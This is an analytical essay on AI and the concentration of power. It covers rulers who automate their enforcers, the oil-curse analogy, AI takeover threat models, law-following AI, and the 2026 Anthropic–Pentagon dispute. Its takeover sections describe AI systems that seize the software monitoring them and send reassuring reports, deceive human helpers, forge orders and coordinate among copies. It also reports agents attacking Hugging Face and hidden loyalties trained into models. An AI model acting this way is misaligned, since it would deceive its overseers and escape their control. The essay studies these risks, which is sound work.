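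Fewer organisations may develop the most capable AI as training becomes more expensive. One estimate is that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI could do AI research might also increase its lead each month. Or a government might merge its country's AI projects into one, for security or to pool their computers.

Access could also narrow inside each organisation. A company's researchers currently need its best models to do their jobs, so many people know what those models can do. If AI replaced the researchers, only a few executives might still know, and an executive could demand a version without the usual restrictions. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. They examined more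 than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. Most could cover a system that a company uses only internally, depending on how courts and regulators interpret "deploy".

A head of state who saw this happening would have the obvious option of taking over the company, using his police and courts to seize its offices and computers. But he would then need somebody to run it for him. Davidson and colleagues imagine an American government that centralises AI development in 2030 under a scientist, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he comes to distrust the Pentagon, he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him too. The armed forces adopt the later systems without detecting the hidden loyalty, and eventually robots surround the White House on his orders.

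The story is invented, and it assumes that nobody else has AI good enough to catch him. But it describes the guardianship dilemma in a new setting, where a project strong enough to give a president obedient soldiers is also strong enough to replace the president.

### Getting the machines into service

Before a ruler has AI enforcers, people have to design, pay for, test and deploy them. Until then, he needs the cooperation of people he intends to do without. Building a military force has always taken many people a long time, and it has been hard to hide because any of them could talk to a journalist or a rival minister.

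Workers at technology companies have sometimes refused to help with military AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies carried on with the work, including Palantir, whose Maven system American forces later used in Iran. The employees changed what Google did, but they could not stop the project while the government could hire other companies.

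Officers have more to lose from AI enforcers than programmers do. The Janissaries deposed Selim III after he built an army that could replace them, and modern armed services also protect the jobs they value, though less violently. In 2008 Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, said that getting more drones and other surveillance aircraft to the war zones had been "like pulling teeth", and blamed people who were "stuck in old ways of doing business". The air force's reluctance delayed him, but he still got many more of the aircraft.

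Officers may also fail to act because each step towards automation looks small. Suppose a ruler plans to automate his army in ten equal steps, choosing at random whose jobs go next. At the start, a coup has a 50% chance of failing, and each step adds 5 percentage points. Suppose also that an officer considers a failed coup no worse than dismissal.

An officer who considers only the next step compares his risk of losing his job in that step with the risk that a coup would fail:

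| Step | Risk of losing his job in this step | Risk that a coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 70% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |

The officer stays loyal until the tenth step, when a coup has a one-in-twenty chance of success. If he had known at the beginning that all ten steps would follow, he would have rebelled then, because a coup had an even chance of success and waiting meant certain dismissal. The ruler therefore gains by presenting each purchase as the last, or as help for the troops. Real officers have even more reason to wait, since a failed coup usually means prison or death.

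Military competition makes such purchases easy to justify. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be wary of fully autonomous weapons but to buy them if their rivals do. They think officers may dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative when the threat from an enemy seems real. A pandemic or natural disaster could let a head of state use emergency powers to introduce AI into civilian government with little legislative oversight.

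Amadori and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, describe a quieter route, in which organisations hand over one decision after another to AI. Commanders may go along with this because they fear losing to an enemy who hesitates less. A soldier may never receive an order that he recognises as wrong, because the handover happens through routine steps, such as a procurement officer signing for a new logistics system or a personnel office leaving some posts empty.

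The transition to AI enforcers is still probably the best chance ordinary officials and soldiers will get to prevent such a regime. That chance is smaller in a country where the ruler has already frightened or replaced the people who might object, and the transition may be very short if AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of robots.

### Would AI income make citizens unnecessary?

A ruler with obedient enforcers still has to pay for them. If the money comes from taxing his subjects' work, he can't let them starve, flee or stop working. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that income from AI would also end rulers' dependence on their subjects' work.

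Their argument starts from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals are often governed worse than others. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare AI profits to oil revenue, which makes a government less dependent on its citizens.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that if AI could do nearly all human work, educating a child would no longer add to anyone's revenue, so governments would have little financial reason to do it. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, which runs out and still needs some people to manage it. They suggest that the effect would have begun if taxes on AI companies in other countries approached the share of state revenue that oil provides in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 per cent). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's state revenue.

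The evidence on oil supports part of this argument. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) examined discoveries of giant oil and gas fields and found that a large one reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent. For a ruler with a 10 per cent chance of falling each year, that would mean a risk of 5 to 7 per cent. His chance of staying in power for ten years would rise from 35 per cent to between 48 and 60 per cent.

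Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, questioned whether oil holds back democracy, since oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that oil or minerals had this effect.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo had averaged the years when oil had this effect with a long earlier period when it did not, including decades when nobody produced any oil.

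Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, nearly all the oil exporters of the developing world seized the companies' assets, and the others negotiated much better terms. These changes first gave their rulers a large oil income that did not depend on their citizens.

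This explanation is plausible, though other things also changed around 1980. The oil states' history shows that governments can take control of a supplier that once seemed too powerful to challenge. But an oil field stays where it is when the foreign engineers leave. A ruler who seized a foreign AI company's local office might get some computers and a model that would soon be out of date, while the researchers and the next model remained abroad. Most rulers would therefore be closer to the position of the oil states in the 1950s than in the 1980s. If foreign AI replaced their workers, these rulers' governments could lose the taxes those workers paid and receive little of the profit.

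There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison between AI and oil. Ross finds that petroleum is the only resource consistently associated with less democracy. Farm products, which people have to produce rather than extract, are seldom associated with bad political outcomes, and AI services are produced too. Drago and Laine's argument depends on how few people are needed to generate the income, so AI could still resemble oil more than wheat, but nobody has data on a state that depends on AI for its income. Results for countries that were already democratic are also mixed, and some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still don't agree that there is a political resource curse, but that there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian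 rule.

Oil has not freed rulers from their enforcers. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that it helps autocratic regimes survive by making rival autocratic groups less likely to overthrow them, and that it is associated with higher military spending, which they suggest may deter coups. In the simplified selectorate model, oil also leaves the ruler dependent on supporters. Ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 cost him 10.1 out of a budget of 100. If oil triples his budget, a challenger can also promise three times as much, so the supporters now cost 30.3. The ruler keeps far more money but still has to spend the same share of his budget on loyalty.

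A ruler with oil income can therefore neglect his taxpayers but has to pay his soldiers, while a ruler with AI enforcers and an ordinary economy could dismiss his soldiers but would still need a population that works.

A comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, drawn by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, suggests that a ruler with both AI enforcers and income that doesn't depend on his subjects would be worse for them than a ruler with only one of these. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did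 when he came to power during a rebellion.

If that is right, the fear of revolt gave Omanis leverage over their ruler, as taxation does for people elsewhere. A ruler who trusted his machines to defeat any revolt would have less reason to buy off his people. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, with Norway as the best example. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, so it is a better example of how a country might avoid the curse than of how one might recover from it.

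### How long would each dependence last?

A ruler would need people to build and deploy his first AI enforcers, but only until enough enforcers were in service. He might eventually stop needing developers too, if AI learned to do AI research without them. But he would then have to either trust new systems that no human had checked or keep his old models and let foreign rivals overtake him.

Dependence on suppliers is likely to last longer, at least for most rulers. No country now makes the most advanced AI chips alone. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A great power might eventually bring the whole supply chain inside its borders. The ruler of a small country could not, so even if he no longer needed his own army, he would have to obey whichever foreign government let him buy the chips. That government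 might restrain him for its own purposes, but it might also be satisfied with the way he rules.

Someone must also have the authority to command the machines, as long as they take commands from people at all. The ruler can limit that authority to a handful of people, or to himself. If he needs even one other person, he still has a coalition, and its only member can demand a great deal for staying loyal.

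Strikes by oil workers give some idea of what a small skilled group can do. In late 1978 a strike in Iran's oil fields cut off most of the Shah's export income. He left the country in January 1979, and the following month his generals declared the army neutral, which brought down his government. In December 2002 managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company stopped work to force out President Hugo Chávez, and production collapsed. But the army stayed loyal to Chávez, and the strike failed after about two months. He dismissed about 18,000 employees and remained president until he died in 2013.

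Both groups did enormous economic damage. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the Venezuelan strikers faced a ruler whose soldiers stayed loyal, and a ruler with obedient machines would always have that advantage. To have power over him, his technicians would have to be able to stop the machines themselves before being arrested or replaced.

Even technicians with that power would protect the public less well than an army of conscripts. A ruler who needs 50 specialists can choose each of them, pay them lavishly and keep their families close enough to threaten. He can't do this with half a million young men, who also have brothers and neighbours in the crowds he wants them to shoot. The specialists would also work far from the violence, and in Milgram's obedience experiments, subjects were much more willing to go along when somebody else gave the shocks.

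The technicians' position is closer to that of the Praetorian Guard. They could make a ruler pay them or replace him with one of themselves, so he would have to treat them with care. The technicians' scruples would determine whether he had to treat anybody else with care. A conscript who refuses to fire prevents a shot immediately, but a technician who refuses to repair the machines may not affect them until the next month. Unless he can stop them that day, he can't prevent a massacre he objects to.

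## Does the argument change if the AI itself seeks power?

An AI system that wanted to rule for itself would also need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people currently provide. This suggests an optimistic argument that even Stalin could not govern without millions of soldiers, policemen, clerks and informers, so a single AI system, however clever, could not rule if people refused to help it.

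The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Lee accepts that AI may become more intelligent than people but doubts that this would make it powerful. The physicist Enrico Fermi and the mathematician Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, yet Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge, because only governments had the resources to enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages. Lee argues that a rogue AI would also begin with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it was trying to displace.

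Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that people make now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. An AI system would therefore need hard power, the ability to get its way by force, which requires much more than breaking into a few computers.

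### A workforce of copies

An AI seeking power would differ from a single dictator in one important respect, because it could fill many enforcement posts with copies of itself. Stalin had to staff his secret police with other people. Holden Karnofsky made this point in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that an AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

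The comparison with the armed forces makes the copies look stronger than they are, because they can only do work that can be done on a computer. They could plan, keep records, do research, trade, break into computers and write to millions of people at once. They could also steer any drone or robot already in service that took commands over a network. But none of them could carry a rifle, load a drone onto its catapult, replace a burnt-out transformer or keep a demolition team out of a data centre. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, but thinks such a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself, though he admits that his account of how they might do so is speculative.

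People can run copies of an AI too. Lee points out that anyone losing to a chess program can start the same program and follow its advice. If one copy of a model turned against people, they could give other copies different goals or ask a rival company's model for help. Karnofsky replies that this would not work if the AIs preferred to cooperate with one another, but he only assumes that they would, in order to ask what would happen next.

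Whether the AI systems stay united therefore matters at least as much as their number. Most of the active agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is a bad sign for anyone planning to use more copies of the same model for defence. The attack is much weaker evidence about how a rival company's model, or a copy retrained for defence, would behave.

### Before there are enough robots

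Until robots can do the physical work, an AI system that seeks power needs human helpers, who can refuse, demand more money or go to the police. The same check has long limited rulers. The AI system could try to overcome it by paying, persuading, threatening or deceiving people.

If the helpers knew they were working for an AI, they would be expensive to pay. In the earlier example with a selectorate of 20, the chance of a lasting place makes up nearly half of what a human challenger offers a defector. An AI system that will need nobody once it has robots can't offer this, so it would have to pay almost twice as much money in advance as the human challenger. Karnofsky imagines AIs promising to treat their helpers better once the AIs are in charge, but a helper would have even less reason to believe this than a dictator's general has to believe the dictator.

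On the other hand, an AI system could get useful work from almost anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that car factories might switch to making robots, much as factories switched to making weapons in wartime. In the meantime, an AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. A human ruler's last indispensable engineer can demand a fortune because few others have his skills. An AI system would already have the skills and need people only for physical work, so it could easily replace a worker who asked for too much.

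Secrecy would be difficult with many helpers, though. Suppose an AI system needs 20 people who understand what it is doing, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If it deceives them, showing each only a harmless-looking part of the work, each person's chance of reporting it might fall to one in 200. It would then have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping its secret with 20 helpers, but less than a 1 per cent chance with a thousand. Deception could keep a small operation secret, but it would be much less reliable for something the size of an arms industry.

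In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman describes in detail how an AI might find helpers. It could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea's government does, and hire people, including criminals, who did not know what they were working for. Shulman concedes that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build the army of a major state. He thinks an AI might also design a biological weapon and use it as a threat, since such a weapon depends more on knowledge than on factories. The AI's opponents could still destroy its servers until it controlled human society or had machines that could manage without people.

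An AI system could also recruit someone who already has an army. Karnofsky mentions that it might threaten political leaders or make a deal with a government. If it won over a head of state, it would not have to persuade his soldiers and clerks one by one, because they would follow him through La Boétie's chain of obedience. The soldiers could still refuse an order, but it would come from a familiar ruler.

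In Shulman's other scenario, the AI systems don't need to recruit anyone. They take control of the servers they run on and the software meant to monitor them, then send reassuring reports. People go on building data centres, robots and automated weapons, both for profit and from fear of rival states. Eventually a government gives its largely automated armed forces an order, and they ignore it. The AI systems depend on human labour until the robots are in service, but this gives people no leverage, because they can't follow La Boétie's advice to stop supporting a tyrant if they don't know they have one.

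An AI system that might fail to seize power also has to consider whether trying is worth the risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that classic arguments about AI takeover assume a system powerful enough to succeed very easily and in many different ways. A weaker system that expects people to delete or retrain it after a failed attempt is in much the same position as an officer considering a coup. If it gets much of what it wants by continuing to cooperate, a one-in-eight chance of keeping its plot secret may not be enough to make it try.

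### Could AI systems take over an army?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 incident, warns that as people give more of their work to AI agents, a rogue group of agents could come to control an AI company and the development of its later models. By then governments and armed forces might depend completely on those models, which would let the group seize hard power.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes this passage and argues that the last step is much harder than it sounds. He sees three ways AI could overcome an army: taking control of existing weapons, building its own, or getting political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down. Any of these would require an AI that wanted to do it and could defeat or deter armed forces, and people careless enough to give it the chance.

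Steckler doubts that the US military would hand AI enough control. It has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which they keep physically secure and off the internet. Steckler once commanded an army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Pilots still fly most of the drones that armed forces call "AI-enabled", and crews have to switch them on or launch them.

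He also argues that armed forces replace their equipment very slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Officials can obstruct software that threatens them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

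This objection is strong against the idea that AI agents could seize today's weapons by hacking, but weaker against Steckler's third route. Most coups succeed without destroying the rest of the army, because the other units stay in their barracks, and an AI system could try to keep them there with forged orders or through a general it had deceived. If soldiers found out in time that a machine was behind the coup, they might well fight, since they could not expect to keep their jobs under it as they might under another general.

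The slowness of military purchasing is also a less reliable protection in wartime. An army can buy robots without first retiring its helicopters, and Ukraine's forces adopted drones far faster than the cavalry gave up its horses. Shulman's scenario assumes an arms race in which AI speeds up factory construction, so that a government could build a robot army within months. The factories may take longer than that. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with the full support of the US government, and did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. AI might shorten the planning considerably, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

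Steckler admits that none of the obstacles is insurmountable alone. His case is that so many unlikely things would have to happen that the whole sequence is improbable. How improbable depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 6 per cent. Now suppose they all depend on how capable the AI is. With probability one half it is so capable that each step has a 90 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance. Every step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

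0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 per cent

The numbers are invented, but the steps in a real takeover would probably be linked in this way, because an AI that was very good at hacking might also be very good at deceiving generals and designing robots. The obstacles Steckler lists are therefore a better reason to expect delay than to be confident of safety.

The dispute depends heavily on timing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. In Christiano's account of what might follow, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), an AI takes over one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and its power snowballs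 until it displaces humanity. Mowshowitz expects many people to doubt the snowball in particular. He lists ways it might stop, such as the AI losing interest once it gets the high score it wanted, or people noticing in time.

If superintelligence arrived within a year, Steckler's obstacles would be greatest, because hardly any robot soldiers would exist and the AI would need people for nearly everything physical. If it arrived after governments had spent a decade automating their armies, many of those obstacles would be gone. Rapid progress in software could therefore lengthen the period in which an AI depends on human helpers, unless it also made robots and factories much quicker to build. Rapid progress would also leave people less time to learn to recognise that they were helping an AI.

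### Loyalty to a person or to a shared goal

A human ruler has to train a model to be loyal to him, which training may not reliably achieve, and then check whether the model is in fact loyal. An AI system that already has its own goals can skip the training, because each new copy starts with the same dispositions.

But identical dispositions don't guarantee a shared goal. If each of a thousand copies wants a high score on its own task, they have reason to compete, like identical misers after the same money. If they all want the same outcome, whichever copy brings it about, they don't have that reason. Christiano thinks current training produces models that want high scores, which could lead them either to compete or to share a goal. In July 2026 some agents probably ruined their own tasks to help the others, so at least some copies can behave as though they share a goal.

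Copies of a power-seeking AI would still have to coordinate. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out that large companies struggle to keep a massive conspiracy from leaking, and claims that an AI has "no such problems" when it works with itself. The July agents shared parameters, but they still often got in one another's way and left records for investigators to read. More capable copies might do better.

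An AI ruler's problem would also grow with time. To stay ahead of rivals, it would have to train more capable successors. It would then face the same difficulty as a human ruler in instilling its chosen goals in a new model and checking that the model had them. It might be better at this than people are. If it wasn't, it could lose power to its own successor.

Keeping copies of one model united for a few months therefore looks easier than making that model reliably loyal to a particular person, as long as the copies can share the model's goal. Over several generations of models, the two problems become much more alike. But the human ruler starts with a large advantage, because he already has legal authority, tax revenue and soldiers who obey him, while the AI system has to acquire them through people who might stop it. A ruler who automated his army and misjudged its loyalty would spare the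 AI system most of that work.

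## Can the power to refuse be built into AI enforcers?

Soldiers must obey orders, but the law also requires them to refuse a few. Some researchers and AI companies want AI systems to do the same, so that machines that replaced a ruler's soldiers could still refuse his criminal orders. Developers can train a model to refuse some things, and in Rivasseau's test four of the 16 models never deleted the evidence. It is harder to decide who should choose which orders a model refuses, and to stop a ruler from removing those refusals.

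### The soldier's duty to refuse

American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

A massacre in Israel led to one of the best-known statements of the duty to refuse unlawful orders. On 29 October 1956, border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages at such short notice that people working outside them could not have known about it. A battalion commander ordered his men to shoot anyone out after five o'clock. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly 50 people coming home from work. Officers in other villages had the same order, and most of them let the workers through. A military court convicted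 eight men and ruled that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it that any soldier should see.

The duty to refuse is narrow because an army can't act together if every soldier weighs every order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how an order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller ones, such as steering a ship to a particular place. This works only if people lower down carry out their part faithfully, but they still have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. In 1956, this kind of judgement kept most of the killing to one village, Kafr Qasim.

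### AI henchmen and law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal only within the law. Developers would design them to refuse any action that broke core parts of constitutional or criminal law. The law would also impose duties directly on the agents, as it already does on companies. Nobody would have to translate statutes into computer code, because language models can already read laws and reason about them.

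Suppose a minister tells an agent to read the private mail of opposition politicians. A henchman would do it and might hide the traces, while a law-following agent would ask for a warrant and refuse if there was none.

In Davidson and colleagues' military scenario, robots had to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody had settled which came first. Building AI enforcers to refuse illegal orders would settle it. It would also help where the threat of punishment doesn't work. A soldier may refuse to shoot prisoners because he fears prison, but a court can't imprison an AI agent, and the ruler who gave the order may control the courts.

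Some AI companies have written rules about power into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using OpenAI's models for "persecution or mass surveillance" or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

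Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to refuse without taking further action on their own. Anthropic allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, but not to deceive or sabotage its principals or resist retraining. OpenAI tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. These limits reduce the harm a model can do when it is wrong about an order. But they also mean a model that refused to help with a coup would not try to stop another model from helping.

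Published rules state what a developer wants, but they don't guarantee that a model will comply. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though they recognised that the attack was unethical. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models. The company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and an army may well want a specialised model.

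### A single point of failure

Torges argues that no single mistake, hack or illegal order can misdirect a whole army today, because so many people would have to go along with it. Automation removes these people, starting at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force's uncrewed escort jets would replace human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. Next, a lead drone ordered to suppress the air defences in an area could work out what each of the other drones should do. Higher-level systems could then direct the lead drones, and so on until the only human left was the one at the top.

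Such an army would act quickly and coherently, but a corrupt order would spread through it unopposed. Anyone who took control at the top would control everything below. Torges considers three ways this could happen: a foreign enemy hacks the system, an insider stages a coup, or the AI systems themselves turn against the government. The danger starts before full automation, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. Like Davidson and colleagues, he expects competition with rivals to push armies in this direction.

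Governments with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, since a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges identifies three kinds of safeguard that armies could borrow from them:

| Safeguard | How it works | Would it stop a ruler's genuine order to shoot protesters? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Cryptographic checks ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders | No |
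| Containment | No one post can reach too much of the force, and its parts do not share one weakness | Only if he needs other people to pass the order on |
| Soundness of command | More than one party must agree to commit the force, or those below can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Possibly |

Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. Soundness of command limits what commanders can do, and it usually needs their consent.

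The American nuclear system fits this argument. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says the system must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. None of these requirements concerns whether the president's order is wise. The president can order a launch without anyone else's approval, and Congress has never passed the bills that would require its consent to a first strike.

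Officers may resist even integrity of command if they worry that it will hinder them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force kept the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect model because they are easier to inspect than AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains how inspectors could distinguish two identical-looking missiles, only one of which a treaty banned, by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. An engineer can test whether a weapon rejects an order without a valid signature, but it is much harder to establish that a model would refuse to fire on a crowd, so it may be safer to require a second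 person's key than to rely on the model's judgement.

### Several suppliers and a cap on command

In the Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues also propose that governments split their purchases of military AI among several independent companies, and that they keep each commander's share of these systems too small for a coup.

Capping the share of the force that each commander directs could help a great deal if commanders decide independently. Suppose a coup needs a fifth of the force, and each commander has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to join one. If five commanders each direct a fifth, a coup needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is willing is about 23 per cent. If 20 commanders each direct a twentieth, a coup needs four of them, and the chance that at least four are willing is about 1.6 per cent.

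The cap is less useful against a head of state, who can give orders to all 20 commanders. It restrains him only while they are people who might refuse. If AI systems replace them, he again directs the whole force himself.

Having several suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw or secret loyalty affects the whole army. But if one company's model refuses an order, the ruler can give the order to another company's model. Refusals would restrain him only if every supplier had to build them in, which would take a law.

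*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a related law in which Congress would set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. ARI bases its case on military effectiveness. Autonomous weapons are most useful when communications fail and decisions have to be fast, but in those conditions AI models are also fragile, operators trust them too readily, and nobody can step in. Commanders might accept this argument more easily than one based on the risk that they are plotters.

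### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested whether one supplier could impose such limits alone. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

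According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

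Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

The day before the deadline, the company's chief executive set out its case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital. But he argued that today's models are too unreliable to control them and, without proper oversight, could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional soldiers show. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations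 without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department argued that a private company should not decide how an army fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

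If Parnell's statement was accurate, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could decide it. They also disagreed about whether mass surveillance was legal. Parnell called it illegal, while Amodei thought some of it was legal because the law had not caught up with AI. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would therefore have protected Americans less than Parnell's statement implied.

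The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She held that the department could choose another supplier but had no legal basis for such broad measures. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a law that defines a supply chain risk more broadly.

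The Washington ruling matters more for AI systems that refuse orders. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the designation does not require hostile intent by the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one of the two majority judges worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A model that refuses unlawful orders could fit that description, so building in such refusals may give the government a legal reason to exclude the company.

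The case was still open in late November 2026. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it would not allow weapons development or battlefield management. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in Judge Lin's account.

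### What could the supplier actually prevent?

Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company might never have known if an official had broken them. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically, see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

Davidson and colleagues think technically enforced terms of service would be a stronger safeguard, because a leader acting alone could not remove them. But the guardianship dilemma applies to suppliers too, since a supplier that can block some uses remotely may also be able to disable an army in the middle of a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the department accused Anthropic of having this kind of power, then dropped the claim.

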